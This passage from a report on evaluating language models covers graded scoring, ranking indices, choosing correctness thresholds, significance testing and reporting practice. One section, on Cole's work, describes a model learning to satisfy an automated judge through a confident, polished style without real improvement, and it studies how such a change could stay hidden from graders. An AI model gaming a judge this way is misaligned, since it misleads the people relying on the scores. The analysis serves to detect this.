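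Partial credit has the opposite weakness, because failed work can still earn many points. *scBench-Long* (2026) tests agents on long analyses of data from individual cells. Only 125 of 1,068 runs (11.7%) reached the right final result, but 1,066 earned some credit when judges graded the process against a rubric. Successful runs averaged 75.9% on the rubric and unsuccessful ones 58.7%. Claude Opus 4.8 had a slightly higher rubric score with the agent software PI than with Claude Code, but it reached the right result more often with Claude Code. *scBench-Long* therefore uses the rubric to diagnose partial progress and the final result to decide whether the science is correct.

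## Choosing a threshold or doing without one

An evaluator who only wants to rank models or uncertainty methods can often use graded scores without setting a correctness threshold. The evaluator still has to choose how much each difference in score counts, and that choice can also change the ranking. Some decisions have only two options, such as whether to send a draft to a client, and for those someone must set a threshold.

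### Comparing every pair of answers

AUROC looks only at pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Several measures extend it to every pair of answers with different scores. Write $y_i$ for the correctness score of answer i. When answer i scores higher than answer j, let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if the uncertainty method is less uncertain about answer i, ½ if it rates the two equally, and 0 otherwise. The measures then share one form:

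$$\text{index} = \frac{\sum_{y_i > y_j} w_{ij}\, s_{ij}}{\sum_{y_i > y_j} w_{ij}}$$

They differ only in the weight $w_{ij}$ that each pair gets:

- The concordance index, common in medical research, gives every pair a weight of 1.
- The coefficient of predictive ability (CPA) comes from Gneiting and Walz (2019), in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves*. It lists the distinct scores in order and weights a pair by the number of steps between its two scores.
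- Rank graduation accuracy, which Raffinetti proposed in 2023, weights a pair by the difference in score, $y_i - y_j$.

If the answers have only two different scores, all three are equal to AUROC.

In the five-answer example from the first section, the scores of answers A to E were 1.0, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. Method 1 reversed the three pairs among A, B and C, and method 2 reversed the three pairs among C, D and E. Each method puts 7 of the 10 pairs in the right order, so they tie on the concordance index. They also tie on CPA, because each loses 4 of the 20 steps. But the score differences in the reversed pairs add up to 1.2 for method 1 and 0.8 for method 2, out of a total of 4.8 for all ten pairs.

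| Index | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Concordance index | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| CPA | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Rank graduation accuracy | 0.75 | 0.83 |

The prediction rejection ratio, a common measure in work on uncertainty, looks quite different. He, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Trust the Performance Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, define an answer's risk as 1 minus its score, after rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1. They accept the answers one at a time, starting with the least uncertain, and keep a running total of the risk. R is the average of these running totals, and the ratio compares it with the results of a random order and of the best possible order:

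$$\text{PRR} = \frac{R_{\text{random}} - R_{\text{method}}}{R_{\text{random}} - R_{\text{best}}}$$

A perfect method gets 1 and a random one gets about 0. For the five answers, R is 1.68 for a random order, 1.20 for the best order, 1.44 for method 1 and 1.36 for method 2. Method 1 therefore gets (1.68 − 1.44)/(1.68 − 1.20) = 0.50, and method 2 gets (1.68 − 1.36)/(1.68 − 1.20) ≈ 0.67. These ratios are rank graduation accuracy on another scale, since 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.50 and 2 × 0.83 − 1 ≈ 0.67. The match is exact whenever no two answers have the same uncertainty, because both measures depend only on the covariance between an answer's score and its place in the method's ranking.

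### From a threshold to a set of weights

Rank graduation accuracy is also an average of AUROC over all thresholds. Two answers with scores of 0.6 and 0.2 form a correct–incorrect pair only while τ lies between those scores, a stretch of length 0.4. Adding up over all values of τ therefore gives each pair a total weight equal to its score difference. If $n_1(\tau)$ answers count as correct at τ and $n_0(\tau)$ as incorrect, then

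$$\frac{\sum (y_i - y_j)\, s_{ij}}{\sum (y_i - y_j)} = \frac{\int n_1(\tau)\, n_0(\tau)\, \text{AUROC}(\tau)\, d\tau}{\int n_1(\tau)\, n_0(\tau)\, d\tau}$$

where the sums run over pairs with $y_i > y_j$. The table shows the calculation for the five answers. Each weight is the width of the range times the number of pairs.

| Range of τ | Correct–incorrect pairs | Weight | AUROC, method 1 | AUROC, method 2 |
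|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 6 | 1.2 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 6 | 1.2 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 to 1.0 | 4 | 1.6 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The weighted averages are 3.6/4.8 = 0.75 and 4.0/4.8 = 0.83. Method 2 scores higher because the top range, where it does better, is twice as wide as the others. CPA weights the four ranges only by their number of pairs (4, 6, 6 and 4), so the methods tie.

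Reporting AUROC at τ = 0.3 puts all the weight on one threshold. A graded index spreads the weight across thresholds, but the evaluator still chooses how. Comparing models involves the same choice, since the average score weights all thresholds equally and a transformed score such as the clipped log-ratio weights them differently.

The weights can matter as much as a threshold. Suppose another grader gave the five answers the square roots of their original scores: 1.00, 0.77, 0.63, 0.45 and 0. The order stays the same, but the widest gap is now at the bottom. Rank graduation accuracy becomes 0.84 for method 1 and 0.73 for method 2, so the winner changes. The concordance index and CPA stay the same because they use only the order of the scores.

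Differences between grades often have no clear size. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) make this point about marking students' work in *How Uncertain Is the Grade?*. Their example scale gives 3 for a fully correct answer, 2 for a partly correct one, 1 for one that contradicts the reference and 0 for an irrelevant one. Nothing shows that the step from 0 to 1 is as large as the step from 2 to 3. Even the order of these grades depends on the purpose, since someone worried about false statements would prefer an irrelevant answer to a contradictory one.

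CPA avoids the problem of distances, but its weights also favour some thresholds. If no two answers have the same score,

$$\text{CPA} = \frac{\rho + 1}{2}$$

where ρ is the Spearman correlation between the scores and the method's ranking. Walz, Eberl and Gneiting (2025), in *Assessing Monotone Dependence*, prove that for continuous scores CPA is an average of AUROC in which a threshold that a share α of the answers fall below gets a weight proportional to α(1 − α). The median gets the most. A threshold that only the top tenth of answers reach gets 36% as much, so CPA says little about how well a method picks out excellent answers.

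Word overlap on short answers produces many tied scores, which need more care. Suppose 45 of 100 answers score 0, five score 0.4, five score 0.5 and 45 score 1. Among these four distinct scores, 0.4 and 0.5 are one step apart and 0 and 1 are three steps apart, so CPA gives a pair of answers scoring 0.4 and 0.5 a third of the weight of a pair scoring 0 and 1. Walz and colleagues replace steps with the share of answers that lie between the two scores, counting half of those at each end. The weights become 0.05 and 0.55, a ratio of one to eleven, which stops a few unusual scores from dominating the result.

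The indices also give different values for the same data. If score and confidence are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, AUROC with the threshold at the median score is 0.73, CPA is 0.74 and the concordance index is 0.67. Comparing a new method's concordance index with an AUROC from an older paper would therefore make the new method look worse than it is.

A plot of AUROC against the correctness threshold τ shows which method is better at each threshold, which no single index does, including rank-calibration error. Gneiting and Walz recommend looking at individual thresholds when some of them matter in their own right.

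### Graded measures still depend on the score

He et al. tested the effect of changing the quality metric without using a threshold. They ran 14 uncertainty methods on summaries by three models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and computed the prediction rejection ratio with each of 31 metrics. The metrics covered relevance, factual consistency, coherence and fluency, and many were scores given by GPT-3.5.

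The table shows four of the methods on Llama 2's summaries of 1,906 emails. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a text lies from 1,000 training examples in the model's internal representation. SummaC and CTC score factual consistency.

| Quality metric | Mahalanobis distance | Mean token entropy | Sequence probability | Model's verdict on its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.21 | −0.02 |
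| SummaC | 0.07 | −0.04 | −0.13 | 0.10 |
| CTC | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.07 | −0.11 |
| GPT-3.5's mark for relevance | 0.18 | 0.23 | −0.09 | 0.10 |

A different method ranks first in each row, even for SummaC and CTC, which are meant to measure the same quality. In the full results for six methods that use the model's internals, Mahalanobis distance ranks first under 16 of the 31 metrics, mean token entropy under 11, and three other methods share the remaining four.

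Some of these wins are too small to matter. Under one metric, mean token entropy beats Mahalanobis distance by 0.1430 to 0.1429, but with 1,906 emails the random error of each ratio is about 0.02. The larger swings can't be due to chance. The model's judgment of its own answer scores 0.10 under SummaC and −0.76 under a coherence metric, which is far worse than a random order.

Human marks on 100 dialogue summaries also gave some uncertainty methods different rankings from the automated metrics, and under many of the human criteria the methods did little better than a random order, if at all. He et al. ran each experiment once, on models now several generations old, but later work on question answering found that rankings there depend on the correctness metric too. Santilli et al. traced much of this dependence to answer length. Ielanskyi et al. showed that it lets researchers pick a metric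 that makes a method look better, a risk that averaging over judges reduces.

### What a third grade reveals

Many evaluators ask a judge only for pass or fail, even though it could give several grades. In *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, Cole (2026) works out what this hides. The paper is about training, where developers reward a model for passing a judge's criteria and want to notice if it learns to satisfy the judge without improving. The argument applies just as well to comparing two models.

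Suppose each pass or fail is determined by whether a hidden score reaches a cut-off. Multiplying every score's distance from the cut-off by the same positive number changes no verdicts. If the scores follow a bell curve, we can infer only how many standard deviations the mean lies from the cut-off from the pass rate. For example, with a cut-off of 0.8, a model with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2 passes 16% of the time, and so does a model with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, because both means are one standard deviation below the cut-off.

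A middle grade separates them. Let scores from 0.4 to 0.8 count as "partly met".

| Model | Not met | Partly met | Fully met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0.6, standard deviation 0.2 | 16% | 68% | 16% |
| Mean 0.5, standard deviation 0.3 | 37% | 47% | 16% |

The share above each cut-off gives one equation, so two cut-offs are enough to find both the mean and the standard deviation. More generally, Cole proves that under the bell-curve model with several criteria, pass-or-fail verdicts leave one scale factor undetermined for each criterion, while three grades with fixed cut-offs leave none.

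To try this on real data, Cole used a judge with seven criteria to grade answers to mathematics and science problems, then stretched the fitted scores for one criterion at a time. None of the 14 stretches (seven criteria on two benchmarks) changed the pass-or-fail results. With three grades instead of two, and the scores stretched by half, a statistical test on 1,024 answers detected each stretch at least 96.5% of the time. The test required exact knowledge of what the results should look like before and after the stretch, so a real evaluator would do worse.

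However many grades a scale has, it hides changes within a grade, such as a rise from 0.45 to 0.75 in the example above. Even exact scores may not distinguish a real improvement from a confident, polished style that impresses the judge. Suppose every criterion partly reflects one shared quality, and call criterion j's sensitivity to it λ_j. A real improvement of size δ in that quality raises the average score on criterion j by λ_jδ, but the style could raise each criterion's average by the same λ_jδ.

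Cole constructed such a case for the mathematics problems. Two versions of a model got the same rewards and the same distribution over all 2,187 possible combinations of grades, although their predicted accuracy differed by 18.25 percentage points. Telling them apart would require outside evidence, such as the true answers.

These cases were constructed, and four searches through ordinary outputs found no natural example of a perfectly hidden change. The statistical model fitted the mathematics and science results only roughly and failed on a medical benchmark, and nobody compared the judge's grades with human grades. The practical advice depends little on the theory, however. Asking a judge for "fully met", "partly met" or "not met" takes almost no extra work and keeps a distinction that a single fail grade loses. An evaluator can still merge the lower two grades later.

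### Testing differences between graded scores

Evaluators sometimes convert graded scores to passes and failures because they know a significance test for pass/fail results. Tests for graded scores are just as simple. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses one to check whether compressing a model has harmed it.

The test starts with the difference between the two models' scores on each question. If the models are equally good, swapping their names on any question should make no systematic difference, and a swap just changes the sign of that question's difference. The test therefore flips the signs at random many times and counts how often the average is at least as large as the one observed. If this happens b times in m rounds, the p-value is

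$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

With five questions, we can check every combination of signs. Suppose the differences are 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and −0.1, which add up to 0.6. Of the 32 combinations, four add up to at least 0.6: the one with all signs positive and the three with a single 0.1 made negative. The p-value is 4/32 = 0.125, so a lead of this size could easily be chance.

Kübler and colleagues applied the test to Llama-3.1 8B's ROUGE-L scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often answer with a common misconception. They compared the original model, which averaged 59.2%, with two compressed versions. They repeated the test after converting the scores to correct or incorrect at a threshold of 0.5, and again after recording only which model scored higher on each question.

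| Compressed version | Average score | p, graded scores | p, higher or lower | p, cut at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 55.3% | 0.00001 | 0.023 | 0.042 |
| 8-bit weights | 58.2% | 0.0014 | 0.0018 | 0.047 |

All six results meet the usual 5% standard, but only barely after the cut. An evaluator who required 1% would detect both losses with the graded scores and neither with the cut.

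If the models attempt each question several times, the evaluator should first average the attempts into one score per question. Counting attempts as separate questions can make a result look far more certain than it is. For example, ten identical reruns would make the sample look ten times larger but add no new evidence.

Comparing two uncertainty methods needs a different test, because an index such as CPA is calculated over the whole set of answers, not for each question. For AUROC, statisticians use a test that DeLong and colleagues published in 1988. It accounts for the correlation between the two methods' errors, which arises because both rank the same answers. Walz and colleagues extend the test to graded scores and apply it to uncertainty methods for language models, so researchers can now use it without applying a threshold to the scores.

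A result that isn't significant doesn't show that two models are equal. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, recommends declaring a margin, such as 2 percentage points, and then testing whether the difference is smaller than that. If the two models get different labels on a share d of the questions, a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of success needs about

$$n = \frac{6.18\, d}{m^2}$$

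questions for a margin of m, even if the true difference is zero. In one of Singh's experiments, two ways of compressing the same model scored within 0.58 points of each other on 1,000 mathematics problems but got different results on 17.7% of them. Showing that they are within 2 points of each other would take 2,730 problems. The same caution applies to a claim that a ranking is robust to the threshold: seeing no significant reversal in a small sample doesn't establish it.

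### Setting a threshold from the cost of errors

Graded measures don't help someone who must decide whether an answer is good enough to use. That decision needs a threshold, set at the lowest quality at which using the answer is still better than the alternative.

Suppose a lawyer can write a memo from scratch in 60 minutes or start from a model's draft. Checking a draft takes 15 minutes. Repairing it takes 100 minutes times the share of required points that it misses, since the lawyer has to research each one and fit it into someone else's text. A draft that covers a share y of the points is worth using if

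$$15 + 100(1 - y) \leq 60$$

which gives y ≥ 0.55. If checking took 35 minutes, the threshold would be 0.75. And if the lawyer had no time to check and one missed point could sink the deal, only a complete draft would do, which is the argument for all-pass scoring on Harvey's legal tasks.

This works when the score measures quality directly. A word-overlap score is only a sign of whether an answer is right, so the evaluator also needs to know how often answers with a given score are right. Let p be that share, let a be the cost of accepting a wrong answer and let b be the cost of rejecting a right one. Accepting is better on average if (1 − p)a is less than pb, or

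$$p > \frac{a}{a+b}$$

With equal costs, p must exceed 0.5. If accepting a wrong answer is four times as costly, p must exceed 0.8. Suppose people mark a random sample of answers and find the following:

| Score | Share of answers that are right |
|---|---|
| below 0.2 | 10% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 45% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 70% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 85% |
| 0.8 and above | 97% |

The threshold should be 0.4 if accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a correct one, and 0.6 if it is four times as bad. Two evaluators with the same data can therefore have good reasons to use different thresholds. But the table covers only one set of questions and one style of answer. Wordier answers would score lower without being wrong more often, so both thresholds would have to be lower.

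### Setting a threshold from human marks

If the threshold only has to reproduce human judgement, the evaluator can have people mark a sample, try different values of τ and keep the one that agrees with them best. Agreement on that sample will look too good because τ was chosen to fit it, as happened with the "optimal" cutpoints in medical studies. Measuring agreement on a second marked sample, not used to choose τ, gives a fair estimate.

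Both samples should be random draws from the answers under test, unlike the sample Janiak and colleagues used. They should also cover every benchmark and prompt in the comparison, because the best threshold can differ between them. With only 200 answers and 90% agreement, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring thresholds may be due to chance.

High overall agreement can hide a biased comparison. Suppose two models each give 100 right answers, and a threshold rejects 12 of the first model's and 2 of the second's because the first writes longer sentences. The threshold labels 93% of the 200 right answers correctly, but these errors alone put the first model 10 answers behind the second. The evaluator should therefore count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately for each model. In a test of uncertainty methods, the equivalent check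 is whether the mislabelled answers have unusually high or low uncertainty.

If agreement is poor even at the best threshold, the evaluator should replace the correctness function.

### Setting a threshold with a panel of experts

Examination boards have a long-standing procedure for turning a professional standard into a pass mark. The best-known version is the Angoff method, which the American testing specialist William Angoff described in 1971. A panel of experts imagines a candidate who is only just good enough to pass, and each expert estimates the probability that this candidate would get each question right. The sum of an expert's estimates is the score that expert would expect from the candidate, and the pass mark is the average of these scores across the panel.

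The method is easy to apply to checklists. Suppose three lawyers consider a memo with four checks and imagine a junior colleague whose work they would barely accept.

| Check | Lawyer 1 | Lawyer 2 | Lawyer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the relevant clause | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| States the deadline | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Estimates the cost | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Proposes a remedy | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Total | 2.8 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

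The average is 2.8 out of 4, so τ is 0.70. A memo can only pass whole checks, so it must pass at least three. Panels often revise their estimates after discussing them and looking at how real candidates did.

The procedure makes the experts' reasoning explicit, but it still depends on their judgement. People find it hard to estimate what a borderline candidate would do, and another panel might arrive at a different mark. The spread of the experts' totals roughly indicates this uncertainty. Here the standard deviation is 0.2, so the standard error for three experts is about 0.12 checks, or 3 percentage points. On a long checklist, an evaluator should test whether the ranking changes as the threshold moves within that range.

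Another difficulty is that AI systems fail differently from junior colleagues. A model might propose an excellent remedy for the wrong clause and still reach the pass mark by passing three of the four checks, though no lawyer on the panel had such a memo in mind. A panel can deal with this by making some checks mandatory, as *Bank-World* does, and applying the pass mark only to the rest.

### A procedure for reporting results

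Whichever method sets the threshold, readers need to be able to judge how much the conclusions depend on it. The following steps cover most comparisons of models or uncertainty methods.

1. Fix the scoring rule before seeing any results. This includes the value of τ, the reason for it, whether a score exactly equal to τ passes, how refusals count, and how a program picks the final answer out of a longer text. On one model, Singh raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 23.2% to 56.6% by changing only the program that extracts the answer.
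2. Report the class balance for each model and benchmark, since AUROC is less reliable when one class is small.
3. Sweep τ across its whole range and plot the results. For models, plot the pass rates and check whether the curves cross. For uncertainty methods, plot AUROC and mark the thresholds at which one class becomes too small to be useful.
4. Count the reversals, with confidence intervals for the differences. To get the intervals, draw questions at random with replacement, keep both systems' results for each drawn question together, and recompute the difference at every τ. Repeat this a few thousand times.
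5. Release the score of every answer, and the answers themselves.

The fourth step is to separate real reversals from noise. Suppose two models answer 500 questions, and at each threshold their labels differ on 100 of them.

| τ | First model's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6 points | 2 to 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 point | −3 to 5 |
| 0.7 | −5 points | −9 to −1 |

The first model is better at 0.3 and the second at 0.7, while the result at 0.5 doesn't show which is better. If the second model had led by only 1 point at 0.7, the curves would still have crossed, but the crossing would have been weak evidence of a reversal. With many thresholds, at least one interval is likely to exclude zero by chance. To allow for this, the evaluator can divide the size of the deviation at each threshold by its standard error and record the largest result in each random redraw. The evaluator then widens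 all the intervals enough to cover 95% of these largest values.

Sharing the scores lets readers choose a threshold based on how much each kind of error matters to them. To evaluate uncertainty methods, they also need each answer's uncertainty, because AUROC depends on how the scores and uncertainties are paired. To replace a faulty correctness function, they need the full text of the answers. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and found none with a margin stated in advance or with published results for individual questions on the tasks in the claim.
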